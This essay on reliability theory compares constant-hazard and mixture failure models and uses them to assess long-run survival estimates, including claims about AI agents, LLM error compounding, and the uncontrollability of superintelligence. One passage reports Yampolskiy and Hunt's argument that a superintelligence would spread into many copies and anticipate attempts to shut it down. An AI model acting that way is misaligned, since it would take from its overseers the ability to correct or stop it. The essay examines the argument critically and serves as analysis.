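# Independent and Correlated Failure Risk in Long-Run Survival Estimates

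## Failure rates, survival and dependence

Reliability theory is the study of how long things work before they fail. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed it to set profitable premiums. Engineers now apply it to cars, memory chips and power stations. A common problem is to estimate the chance that a system will last for a long time from a failure rate measured over a short one. The rate alone is not enough, because the answer also depends on whether the system faces a new risk at every moment or whether it either has or lacks a flaw from the start.

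Two hypothetical machines each fail on 1% of first steps. The dice machine rolls a fair hundred-sided die at every step and fails when the die shows a one. The batch machine comes from a large batch in which one unit in ten is defective. A defective unit fails on a random 10% of steps, and the other units never fail. A unit picked at random from the batch therefore has a 10% × 10% = 1% chance of failing on its first step, the same as the dice machine. First-step tests, each on a new unit, could not distinguish the two designs, however many were run.

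### Steps, survival and hazard

A *step* is the unit over which someone counts risk. It can be an action, a task, a day or a century, and a figure such as 1% means little without its unit. The right unit is not always obvious. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. In one run the agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but the only two that mattered were the ones that changed something in an outside system, when it renamed a user account and sent a message to the wrong colleague. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task.

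*Failure* needs a definition too, and NIST leaves that to the engineer and the customer. Mathematically, a plane crash and a factory tool that drifts slightly out of specification are the same kind of event.

The *survival probability*, S(n), is the probability that no failure has occurred in the first n steps. The *hazard* is the probability of failing at the next step, given survival so far, so it excludes units that have already failed. Suppose 1,000 units go into service, 500 fail in the first year and 5 more fail in the thirteenth month. The hazard for that month is 5 in 500, or 1%.

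To survive n steps a system has to survive each one in turn, so the survival probability is a product:

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)),

where h(k) is the hazard at step k. Wang and colleagues use the same expression for agents. It holds for any process at all, whether or not the steps influence one another, because each hazard already takes the earlier survival into account. What differs from model to model is how the hazard changes along the way.

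In the simplest case it doesn't change. If the hazard is the same number p at every step, the product becomes

S(n) = (1 − p)^n.

This is the *constant-hazard model*, and it describes the dice machine exactly. With p = 1%, the machine has a 90% chance of surviving 10 steps, a 37% chance of surviving 100 and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Its chance of survival drops below one half at step 69. The chance of lasting a year is roughly 3% if the risk is 1% per day, but more than 99.9% if it is 1% per century.

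A constant hazard is convenient for two reasons. It is memoryless, meaning that a dice machine that has run for 500 steps without failing has the same prospects as a new one. It also gives the same chance of success however the time is divided. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates this with an hour-long task, for which the chance of success is the same whether the hour is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

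The batch machine has neither property. Its hazard starts at 1%, falls to about 0.4% after ten steps without a failure, and is below 0.01% after fifty. The hazard falls because defective units drop out, not because any unit improves, so a unit that is still running is increasingly likely to be sound. The machine's survival probability levels off at 90%, the share of sound units in the batch.

Real equipment often shows both patterns. When engineers plot a product's failure rate against its age, they tend to get what NIST calls the bathtub curve, in which the rate starts high, falls quickly over the first weeks or months, stays flat for a long time, and rises at the end as parts wear out. A mixture of sound and defective units would produce the early fall. A constant hazard is a fair description of the flat stretch, where most systems spend most of their lives. This supports using the constant-hazard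 model for hardware of this kind, but the evidence comes from observing large populations of a product over many years, and someone assessing a new kind of system lacks such data.

### Independence and correlation

The *conditional probability* of an event is its probability given that another event has happened. Two events are *independent* if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other.

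Now suppose both machines keep running after a failure. If the dice machine fails on its first step, the chance that it fails on its second is still 1%. If the batch machine fails on its first step, it must be one of the defective units, so the chance that it fails on its second is 10%. If it doesn't fail on its first step, that chance falls slightly below 1%, to 0.91%. The batch machine's steps are therefore dependent, even though the first has no effect on the second, because the chance of failure on both depends on whether the unit was defective from the start.

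Independence is also relative to what one knows. Someone who knew a unit was defective would treat its steps as independent, each with a 10% chance of failure. The steps are dependent only for someone who can't tell which kind of unit they have.

*Correlation* puts a number on dependence. For two steps that each fail with probability p, it is

(P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

which is zero if the steps are independent and one if they always fail together. For the dice machine, the probability that two given steps both fail is 1% × 1%, and the correlation is zero. For the batch machine it is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, and the correlation comes to about 0.09.

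That looks small. Yet it accompanies the whole difference between a 0.004% and a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The reason is that the same correlation holds between *every* pair of steps, the first and the thousandth as much as the first and the second. A correlation of 0.09 between neighbouring steps that faded away over longer gaps would do much less for long-run survival. (For this reason a measured correlation is of limited use unless one also knows how far it reaches.)

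Dependence can also reduce the chance of survival. For example, a machine might have a drum of 100 slots, one of them bad, that starts at a random slot and advances by one at each step. Averaged over many such machines, the failure rate at every step is 1%, the same as for the dice and batch machines. But the drum machine is certain to fail within 100 steps, while the dice machine has a 37% chance of surviving them and the batch machine a 90% chance.

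*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on AI agents, describes how dependence between steps affects the chance of completing a chain of them. If the steps are independent, that chance is the product of their success rates. It can be higher than the product if failures cluster in some sessions and leave others free of failures, and lower if good and bad fluctuations compensate for one another.

### Failures that end the process and failures that recur

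Some failures are final, such as a blown fuse, a patient's death or a species' extinction. Others can happen again because someone repairs or restarts the system. NIST uses separate terms for the two cases. A hazard applies only to first failures, in a population whose failed members leave permanently. For a repairable system, the corresponding quantity is the average number of failures per unit of time. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both are called "failure rate". A glossary from the Idaho National Laboratory (INL) lists both meanings under that entry and gives them the same symbol.

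How much correlation matters depends on whether a machine can recover from failure. If both machines restart after every failure and run for 1,000 steps, each will fail about ten times on average, because the average is 1,000 × 1% regardless of correlation. But most dice machines will fail between five and fifteen times, while nine in ten batch machines will never fail and the tenth will fail about a hundred times. An operator who owns many machines and pays a small, fixed repair bill for each failure can budget from the 1% figure alone. If a single failure is fatal, the 1% figure is far from enough, because survival also depends on how failures are correlated.

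Many real processes fall in between, because something may catch an error before it becomes a failure. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model of an agent that has three possible states: clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers from an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of returning to the clean state, about 60% do. The parameters are illustrative and don't come from data, but they show how far off an estimate can be if it counts every error as a terminal failure.

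### One system over time and many copies at once

The correlation discussed so far is between different steps of one machine. Whether different machines are correlated at the same step is a separate question, and it can have a different answer.

If the share of defective units in a large batch is already known, observing one randomly drawn unit gives almost no information about another. The correlation is between steps within each unit, not between units. The opposite happens when a hundred dice machines share a single die. Each machine still has a fresh 1% risk of failure at every step, with no correlation over time, but all the machines fail at the same moment.

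Whether the shared die is better or worse depends on what the owner needs. The chance that at least one of the hundred machines fails on a given step is 63% with separate dice and 1% with the shared die, so the shared die is better if any single failure would be a disaster. If the machines are there to back one another up, separate dice are better, because they will practically never take out all hundred at once, while the shared die does so on 1% of steps. The standard rule for systems in which every part has to work is to multiply the parts' survival probabilities, but NIST states explicitly that the components must be independent.

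Many AI agents may share one underlying model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents with a common base model or common tools may fail in correlated ways, but adds that evidence of this from deployed systems is still limited.

### From short trials to long use

The choice of model would matter less if trials lasted as long as the use they are meant to inform. If a step is a day and a laboratory tests 100 machines of each design for ten days, removing any that fail, it should expect nine or ten dice machines and six or seven batch machines to fail. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. Over 1,000 days, a little under three years, a dice machine has a 0.004% chance of surviving and a batch machine has a 90% chance, which is about twenty thousand times as high. The laboratory would learn very little from the ten-day trial about which design to choose for that length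 of use.

An analyst who mistakenly applies the constant-hazard model to the batch will reject a design even though 90% of its units would have run indefinitely. One who mistakes the dice machine for a batch will rely on something that is almost sure to fail. A better trial would restart the failed units and keep testing them, because a defective batch unit keeps failing about once every ten days and a dice machine does not. This is possible only where failures can recur.

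Failure rates are harder to estimate for more reliable systems. According to NIST, the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of failures observed and hardly at all on the number of units tested. For example, five failures among ten units give more information than two failures among a thousand. When failures are very rare, the data provide little information about the rate and less about how it changes over time, so estimates have to rely on assumptions.

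Safety evaluations of language models typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculates the risk of at least one bad output as one minus the product of per-query survival probabilities, but lets each query have its own probability of going wrong. Much of the risk then often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small evaluation may never include. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes existing benchmarks as covering episodes of minutes, and lists how to define "survival" for agents that run for hours or days among its open questions.

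*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that multiplying step success rates can mislead. It tested 19 AI models on single software subtasks and on chains of up to 20 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, which under independence implies a 35% pass rate on the longest chains, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Pooled over all the models, and excluding groups of tasks with chains that no model ever passed, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. Correlation is one plausible explanation, since a model that succeeds in the early part of a chain tends to succeed in the later part. Grading also accounts for some of the gap, because a chain can pass even if some intermediate subtasks don't meet the standard applied to them when they are tested alone. The paper does not determine how much of the gap is due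 to each.

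## The argument that repeated risk makes failure nearly certain

A dice machine that runs for long enough will fail, and some writers hold that the same is true of anything that has to stay safe indefinitely. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Every step carries some risk.
2. The risk stays above a fixed floor however long the system has survived.
3. The steps never end.
4. One failure is final.

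If all four conditions hold, the survival probability falls to zero. Advocates tend to argue for the risk and the finality of failure without stating the assumption that the risk has a floor, although the argument depends mostly on it.

### The "perpetual safety machine"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made versions of this argument for a decade. An early version appears in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, which cites picked locks, prison escapes, emptied bank vaults and broken cryptographic protocols as evidence that every security system eventually fails. The paper calls this claim the Fundamental Theorem of Security, and its advice to anyone whose system has not failed yet is to "just wait longer". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy calls the claim a thesis, which is more accurate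 because it is based on past cases and not on a derivation.

Most security work can tolerate an eventual failure, but Yampolskiy argues that controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every domain, cannot. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the victim of an ordinary hack gets a new password and credit card, but that an existential risk allows only one chance. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling such a system to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever made, with no bugs on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

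He turned to compounding later in the same interview, while discussing formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Verification might reach 99.9%, he said, and more resources would bring it closer to 100%, but it would never get there. He concluded that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still run into a problem.

That is about 3 × 10^18 decisions. With a constant hazard, the risk per decision must be about 2 in 10^19 for a system to have an even chance of getting through them all, which is far too small for any test to measure. But the 99.9% describes confidence in a proof, which is either sound or unsound. It can't be a success rate per decision, because half of all such systems would then fail within a microsecond. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a program has no flaw should give it at least a 99.9% chance of getting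 through the century without a failure caused by a flaw, however many decisions it makes. "Never 100%" implies "eventually a problem" only if the missing 0.1% is a new risk at each decision.

Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt extend the period much further in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They argue that the risk from AI should be counted for every decade of humanity's future, which could last billions of years. For humanity to have an even chance of surviving one billion years under a constant hazard, the risk per decade can be no more than about seven in a billion.

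Yampolskiy puts the chance that superintelligence will cause human extinction above 99%. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said this figure reflects the impossibility of control, which makes disaster "a question of time". He did not calculate it by multiplying the risks at each step. In another interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, he said one reason he does not put the chance at 100% is that his argument might contain a mistake. That doubt does not compound over time, because the same mistake would apply in every century.

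### When survival falls to zero

S(n) is the product of the factors 1 − h(k), so if every hazard h(k) is below 1, S(n) tends to zero exactly when the hazards sum to infinity.

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For any number x, 1 − x is at most exp(−x), where exp is the exponential function. Multiplying these inequalities together gives

S(n) ≤ exp(−(h(1) + h(2) + … + h(n))).

As the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and takes S(n) with it.

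Now suppose the sum is finite. Then the hazards after some step m add up to less than one half. For two hazards a and b, (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Repeating this for more factors shows that the chance of surviving a run of steps is at least one minus the sum of their hazards. A system that survives through step m therefore has more than an even chance of surviving all later steps. Its chance of surviving through step m is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is also positive, and S(n) never drops below half of it.

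(The proviso matters because a single hazard of 1 ends survival whatever the sum. The drum machine described earlier has such a step.)

The proof does not assume independence, so the fact that real failures are not independent does not by itself refute the argument. If the hazard never falls below some floor c, then S(n) is at most (1 − c)^n, however strongly the steps depend on one another. Suppose a machine has a hazard of 1% on calm days and 5% on stormy ones, and storms come in clusters. Its steps are correlated, but its chance of lasting 1,000 days is still at most 0.004%, the same as the dice machine's.

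A floor under the hazard is enough to make the survival probability tend to zero, but it isn't necessary. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they fall towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The probability of surviving n steps is then 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. If the hazards are the squares of those numbers, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the survival probability is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which levels off at one half. Correlation between steps keeps the survival probability from tending to zero only if it makes the hazards fall fast enough for their sum to be finite. It does so in the batch machine, where the hazards add up to about 0.105 over an unlimited number of steps.

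### How little a per-step figure settles

The minimum risk assumed in this argument must apply to the hazard, which is the risk of failure *given survival so far*. A minimum on the unconditional risk, which ignores survival so far, guarantees much less.

A hypothetical bank employs 100 night guards, one of whom takes bribes and will let robbers into the vault whenever he is on duty. The bank can't tell which one it is. It could pick one guard at random for a permanent post, draw a new name every evening from the full list, or put all 100 on a rota in random order. Under each arrangement the risk of a robbery on any given night is 1%. The chance of at least one robbery is very different:

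| Nights | Permanent guard | New draw each night | Rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

If each of n steps has an unconditional risk p, the chance of at least one failure lies between p and the smaller of np and 1. It can't be lower than p because the first step alone carries that risk, and it can't be higher than np because adding the separate risks counts cases with several failures more than once. The chance equals p if all the steps fail or succeed together, as with the permanent guard, and reaches the upper limit if no two steps can both fail, as on the rota.

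On the rota, as in the drum machine, dependence makes survival less likely than it would be under independence, because each quiet night leaves one fewer honest guard still to serve. After 50 quiet nights, the hazard has risen to 2%. With a new draw each evening it is still 1%, and with a permanent guard it has been zero since the second night. The correlation between any two nights on the rota is only about −0.01.

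The upper limit is useful because it requires no assumption about dependence. If each step carries a risk of one in a billion, then 1,000 steps carry a total risk of at most one in a million, and an operator who can accept that risk does not need to know how the failures are correlated. Once np exceeds 1, the per-step risk alone barely constrains the total risk. Even if each decision by Yampolskiy's imagined system carried a risk of only one in a quadrillion (10^15), the chance of a failure during the century could be anywhere from one in a quadrillion to 100%.

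### LeCun's argument about generated text

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then at Meta, applied the constant-hazard formula to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. His slides for a talk at MIT, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), show all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If every token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed" without a major redesign. He accepted that training could reduce e, but not that it could remove the problem.

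Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a fully correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate is 1% per token, and about every 700 tokens if it is 0.1%. At either rate, a model would be unlikely to write even a few pages without an error.

The slide was unchanged in LeCun's Harvard lecture the following year, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). By September 2025 it included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, a report in the trade publication PPC Land. LeCun had already called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The argument doesn't need independence, though, since a positive lower bound on e would be enough. Its doubtful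 parts are the size of e and the idea that a mistake takes the answer out of the correct tree.

By definition, a sequence that leaves that tree can never come back, but a wrong statement need not take it out of the tree. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can write a wrong answer, then revise it and finish with the right one. If only the final answer counts, that text never left the tree, and nearly any draft can still lead to a correct answer. The risk is then concentrated in the few tokens that commit the model to its conclusion, so a constant e for every token describes it poorly.

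Miranda suggests an alternative model in which a text that goes off track can return. If a text on track has a 1% chance of going off at each token, and one off track has a 10% chance of returning, the probability of being on track levels off at 10/11, or about 91%. With the same 1% chance of error, LeCun's formula gives a 0.004% probability of still being on track after 1,000 tokens. Miranda proposes testing which model better fits systems that work with an automatic checker, but does not report results.

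Later models did not deteriorate with length as LeCun's argument had led people to expect. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and they do better on hard problems as a result. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed about twice as many of the longest chains as independent errors would imply. These results contradict the forecast that the problem would be crippling at the lengths people actually use, but they don't contradict the algebra. Unrepaired errors would still ruin a sufficiently long output if their rate stayed above some positive minimum, and Toby Ord has found that a constant hazard fits some data on long agent tasks reasonably well. Brown University (2026) reported in April that LeCun still considered large language models essentially a dead end and favoured systems that learn from images,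 video and other sensory data.

### Testing the premises

Yampolskiy grants exceptions to the premise that every step carries some risk. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier version of the paper mentioned above, he accepts that developers can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe and that it is "in every sense" safe. He told Fridman much the same about small deterministic programs. But he argues that the method does not extend to software that learns and rewrites its own code, or to claims about the physical world, and that the verifier is itself a program that someone has to verify. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that anyone could *prove* an advanced system safe, but they leave open whether the system has a flaw. Hardware can also break even when the program is perfect, so the premise may well be true of every physical machine, but for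 reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

The assumption that failure is final is easier to defend for the outcomes Yampolskiy has in mind, since extinction allows no repairs. But the 2016 paper's examples of AI failure, which include a chatbot that became abusive and a champion-level Go program that lost a game, were all recoverable. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from doing something unintended to destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy replied that the damage is proportionate to what a system can do, so today's failures are small only because today's systems are limited. That may be right, but the argument depends on compounding the rate of final failures, and a list of recoverable ones does not establish that rate. Wang and colleagues' model of agents that recover from errors illustrates how much the rates of recoverable and final failures can differ.

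Most systems take a limited number of steps. An answer has a last token, and operators retire machines. Yampolskiy and Hunt reply that nobody could retire a superintelligence, because it would exist in many copies and would anticipate attempts to switch it off. If so, humans couldn't limit how long it runs. But over an unlimited period, the same argument applies to humanity, which a commenter on the LessWrong essay *Designing for perpetual control* observed also seems to be a "perpetual learning machine". If humanity faces any fixed minimum risk per century, from asteroids or war for example, its survival probability tends to zero with or without AI. Anyone arguing against building superintelligence therefore has to show that it would raise the risk over some particular period, and repetition alone can't establish that.

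The 2016 paper supports the remaining assumption, a floor on the risk, with history, in which it finds no safety or security measure that did not eventually fail. Its examples are mostly *kinds* of measure, however. People have picked locks, for example, but many individual locks are never picked. Hazards can also fall over time, as defective units drop out or engineers remove the faults they find. Yampolskiy's strongest reason to expect otherwise is that an advanced AI would keep changing. In a 2024 remark that opens *Designing for perpetual control*, he says that a perpetual safety device would have to guarantee that each new iteration is just as safe. Self-modification could introduce new risk with every version, in which case a good record for the old version would be only limited evidence that the new one is safe.

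The argument's defenders can best reply that no known system has a hazard that falls to zero. Hardware wears out, attackers learn, and conditions change in ways designers did not foresee. Critics can answer that nobody could observe such a fall, since any finite record fits both a hazard that keeps falling toward zero and one that settles slightly above it. The defenders' reply is still plausible, and it is probably correct for physical systems over unlimited time.

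If the annual risk of failure never falls below some floor above zero, failure is certain eventually, but how likely it is by a given date depends on how high the risk is. To guarantee a 99% chance of failure within a century, the floor would have to be about 4.5% per year. A floor of one in a million per year guarantees only a 0.01% chance over the same period.

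## Fixed but unknown failure rates: when survival levels off

The batch machine's survival probability levels off at 90% because most of its units never fail. This is a simple *mixture model*, in which every system has its own fixed failure rate, but the rate differs between systems or is unknown. In any such model, the probability of surviving indefinitely depends only on the probability that the rate is exactly zero. Survival over a realistic period also depends on how probable each nonzero rate is.

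### Two types of system

Suppose a share π of systems has a *latent flaw*, a defect that is present from the start but has not yet shown itself. (The letter π is just a label for a proportion here.) A flawed system fails with probability q at each step, independently of its other steps, and a sound system never fails. A sound system is certain to survive n steps, and a flawed one survives them with probability (1 − q)^n. Weighting the two cases by how common they are gives

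S(n) = (1 − π) + π(1 − q)^n.

The second term shrinks to zero as n grows, so S(n) falls towards 1 − π and never goes below it. The value of q doesn't affect that limit, only how quickly S(n) approaches it. Half of the flawed systems have failed after about 0.69/q steps, which is about seven steps if q is 10% and about 700,000 if q is one in a million. Well before then, the curve looks much like one that will fall to zero.

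The flawed share of the systems that have survived n steps is π(1 − q)^n / S(n), and the hazard at the next step is q times that share. In the batch machine, the flawed share falls from 10% at the start to 3.7% after ten steps and 0.06% after fifty.

Two given steps both fail with probability πq², and each fails with probability πq. Putting these into the formula for correlation gives

correlation = q(1 − π) / (1 − πq)

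for every pair of steps (0.09 for the batch machine). If flawed systems fail only rarely, the correlation is tiny. With π = 10% and q = one in a million, it is less than one in a million, and no realistic experiment could distinguish it from zero. Survival still levels off at 90%, whereas truly independent steps with the same average risk would eventually bring it to zero. A measured correlation close to zero is therefore weak evidence against a latent flaw.

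### Cure models in medicine

Medical statisticians arrived at this formula because some cancer patients recover. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, credit the first such model to a 1949 paper by J. W. Boag, who had collected survival times from several treatment centres in England. Boag reasoned that if doctors had treated most of a group of patients early, many would be alive and free of symptoms ten years later, and the survival times of those who had died would show the usual spread. He proposed that treatment permanently cures a proportion of patients and that the others remain liable to die of cancer, with log-normal survival times (the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve).

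Boag fitted the model to records of 121 women with breast cancer. Maller and colleagues reanalysed the same records without assuming a particular distribution and estimated that 30% of the women were cured (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%). In 1952 Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage used a simpler version. According to *Cure models in survival analysis* (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017), it has an exponential survival curve for the uncured patients, which means their hazard is constant. It is therefore the two-type formula in continuous time, with 1 − π as the share of patients cured.

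Cured patients still die of other causes, but the curve counts only deaths from the disease, and patients who die of anything else leave the study. Similarly, a machine's survival curve can level off for one kind of failure while other kinds continue to accumulate, so anyone who claims that a system is free of flaws has to specify which failures the claim covers.

Other fields use the same model under other names. Economists who study unemployment call it a split-population model, because some people never find another job. Engineers speak of a limited-failure population, and *Limited failure population life tests* (Meeker, 1987) gives an example close to the batch machine. A small proportion of new electronic components have defects that a simple inspection can't detect but that eventually cause failure, while the rest have practically no chance of failing under carefully controlled conditions.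 Meeker showed how to estimate the defective share from tests of limited duration, provided we assume a distribution for how long the defective components last.

### Any spread of rates

Few real populations divide neatly into two types. More generally, the failure rate p can vary between systems in any way at all, as long as it stays fixed within each one. A system with rate p survives n steps with probability (1 − p)^n, so for a system picked at random,

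S(n) = the average of (1 − p)^n over the distribution of p.

As n grows, this average tends to the probability that p is exactly zero. To see why, choose any small positive number ε. Systems with a rate of zero always survive, so S(n) is at least P(p = 0). Systems with a rate of at most ε contribute no more than P(p ≤ ε) to the average, and the others contribute no more than (1 − ε)^n. Together,

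P(p = 0) ≤ S(n) ≤ P(p ≤ ε) + (1 − ε)^n.

For any fixed ε > 0, the last term goes to zero as n grows. As ε then shrinks to zero, P(p ≤ ε) falls to P(p = 0), so the upper and lower bounds meet.

In software engineering this limit is the *probability of fault-freeness*. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, recommend it for long-lived systems because it is a lower bound on survival over any period. In their example, a system must respond correctly to 10,000 demands. We can be about 90% sure that it will if we show either that it fails on at most one demand in 100,000 or that its software has a 90% chance of containing no relevant fault. Over a million demands, a failure rate of one in 100,000 leaves a 0.005% chance of survival, while a 90% chance of fault-freeness still guarantees at least a 90% chance of survival.

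The bound gives no information about what happens if there is a fault, so a high long-run limit is compatible with a very dangerous start. Strigini and Povyakalo consider aircraft software with a 90% chance of having no fault that could cause a catastrophe. If a fault meant a 1% risk of catastrophe on every flight, they expect that people would find this unacceptable. An aircraft type with such a fault would have a 63% chance of a catastrophe within its first hundred flights.

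An analyst who knows only the average failure rate, m, might put it into the constant-hazard formula. If the true model is a mixture, the result will be too pessimistic or at best exactly right. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which applies to *convex* functions, those whose graph bends upwards. The average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average. For any n of at least 1, (1 − p)^n is convex in p, and so

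S(n) ≥ (1 − m)^n.

Suppose half of a group of systems never fail and the other half have a 2% chance of failing at each step, for an average failure rate of 1%. After 100 steps, all of the first half and 13% of the second half survive, or 57% overall. If every system had a 1% failure rate, 37% would survive. Overall survival is higher in the mixed group because the below-average rate raises survival in the first half by more than the above-average rate lowers it in the second.

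Fitting the constant hazard to a longer trial doesn't remove the bias. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that if someone replaces a spread of rates with a single rate that gives the same chance of passing a trial, the prediction for later steps can only become more pessimistic. The batch machine has a 93.5% chance of surviving ten steps, the same as a machine with a constant hazard of 0.67%. Extrapolating that hazard to 1,000 steps gives a survival probability of 0.12%, but the correct figure is 90%.

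A safety engineer may accept an error in that direction. But the guarantee depends on each system having a fixed failure rate, and the drum machine, for example, doesn't have one.

### Three models with the same risk on the first step

The constant-hazard model has no variation between systems, and the two-type model has a large group with a rate of exactly zero. Models in which rates vary smoothly lie between these two. A common choice is the *Beta distribution*, a family of curves for an unknown proportion, with two parameters that set the curve's shape. Beta(1, 99) has the density 99(1 − p)^98, where p is the failure rate. Its average is 1%, and low rates are the most common. About 37% of systems have a rate above 1%, and only one in 160 has a rate above 5%.

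Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^n and integrating over all rates from 0 to 1 gives a simple result:

S(n) = ∫ 99(1 − p)^(n + 98) dp = 99/(99 + n).

A new system in any of the three models has a 1% risk of failing on its first step. Their survival probabilities then separate:

| Steps | Constant 1% | 10% chance of a flaw, q = 10% | Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.5% | 90.8% |
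| 100 | 36.6% | 90.0% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.0% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 90.0% | 1.0% |

At ten steps, the survival probabilities under the constant and Beta models differ by less than half a percentage point, so a trial would need tens of thousands of systems to tell the models apart reliably. At 1,000 steps, survival is about two thousand times as likely under the Beta model.

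The Beta model's survival probability still tends to zero. Many of its systems have very low failure rates, but the probability that a rate is exactly zero is zero. Survival falls as a *power law*, which is slower than the exponential fall under a constant hazard. Once n is large, ten times as many steps cut the survival probability to about a tenth. After n steps without a failure, the hazard is 1/(100 + n), which is 1% at first, 0.5% after 100 steps and 0.09% after 1,000. These hazards tend to zero, but so slowly that their sum is infinite.

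The tail of the survival curve depends heavily on the few systems with the lowest failure rates. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that a power law can last only if rates can be arbitrarily close to zero. If every rate is above some positive minimum, survival eventually falls exponentially. In the Beta model, about 1% of systems have a rate below one in 10,000. Without those systems, the survival probability at 100,000 steps would drop from 0.1% to about one in 22 million. If they instead had a rate of exactly zero, the survival probability would never fall below 1%. Changing one system in a hundred therefore determines whether long-run survival falls exponentially, falls as a power law or levels off, but would hardly affect results over the first hundred steps.

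The steepness of the power law depends on how densely the rates cluster near zero. If the density there is approximately c × p^(α − 1), then S(n) is approximately c × Γ(α) × n^(−α) for large n, where Γ is the gamma function, a smooth extension of the factorial. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) derives this for AI models that make repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty, and *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) gives an exact formula for the whole Beta family. Beta(1, 99) has α = 1. Beta(0.1, 9.9) has the same average rate of 1% but α = 0.1, because far more of its systems have rates close to zero. Its survival probability is 63% at 1,000 steps and still 31% at a million, so someone could easily mistake its curve for one that had levelled off.

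If each system keeps running at its own failure rate after a failure, the Beta model averages ten failures per system in 1,000 steps, like the other two models. The failures are spread across systems less evenly than under the constant hazard, but more evenly than in the two-type model. About 9% of systems in the Beta model have no failures in 1,000 steps, and about 15% have at least twenty.

The average wait for the first failure is 100 steps with a constant hazard. It is infinite in the two-type model, because most systems never fail, and also in the Beta model, even though every system there eventually fails. (The average wait is the sum of S(n) over all n from zero, which in the Beta model is 99/99 + 99/100 + 99/101 + … and grows without limit.) Ord advises caution with such averages because they depend on lifetimes far longer than any that people have observed. The median is more informative.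 Half of the systems in the Beta model fail within 99 steps, compared with 69 for the constant hazard.

Knowing the correlation between steps as well as the average failure rate would narrow the estimate of long-run survival, but would still leave it very uncertain. In any mixture, the correlation is the variance of p divided by m(1 − m), which is about 0.0099 for Beta(1, 99). A two-type model in which 50.5% of systems have a flaw and fail on 1.98% of steps has the same average rate and the same correlation. The two models therefore give the same survival probabilities over one step and over two. At 1,000 steps, the Beta model's survival probability is 9%, while the two-type model's has levelled off at 49.5%.

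### Falling hazard without improvement

In both the two-type and Beta models, the population's hazard falls even though no individual system gets safer. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) explains the general mechanism. A population's hazard is the average of its surviving members' hazards, and this average falls because high-risk members leave sooner than low-risk ones.

The size of the shift has a simple formula. Let h be the average rate among the current survivors. Each of them survives the next step with probability 1 − p, and reweighting the survivors accordingly lowers the average by

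(variance of p among the survivors) / (1 − h).

In a mixture of fixed failure rates, the hazard never rises, because the variance of the survivors' rates can't be negative. It stops falling only when all the survivors have the same rate. For a new machine from the batch, the variance is 0.0009, and one step without a failure lowers the hazard from 1% to 0.91%.

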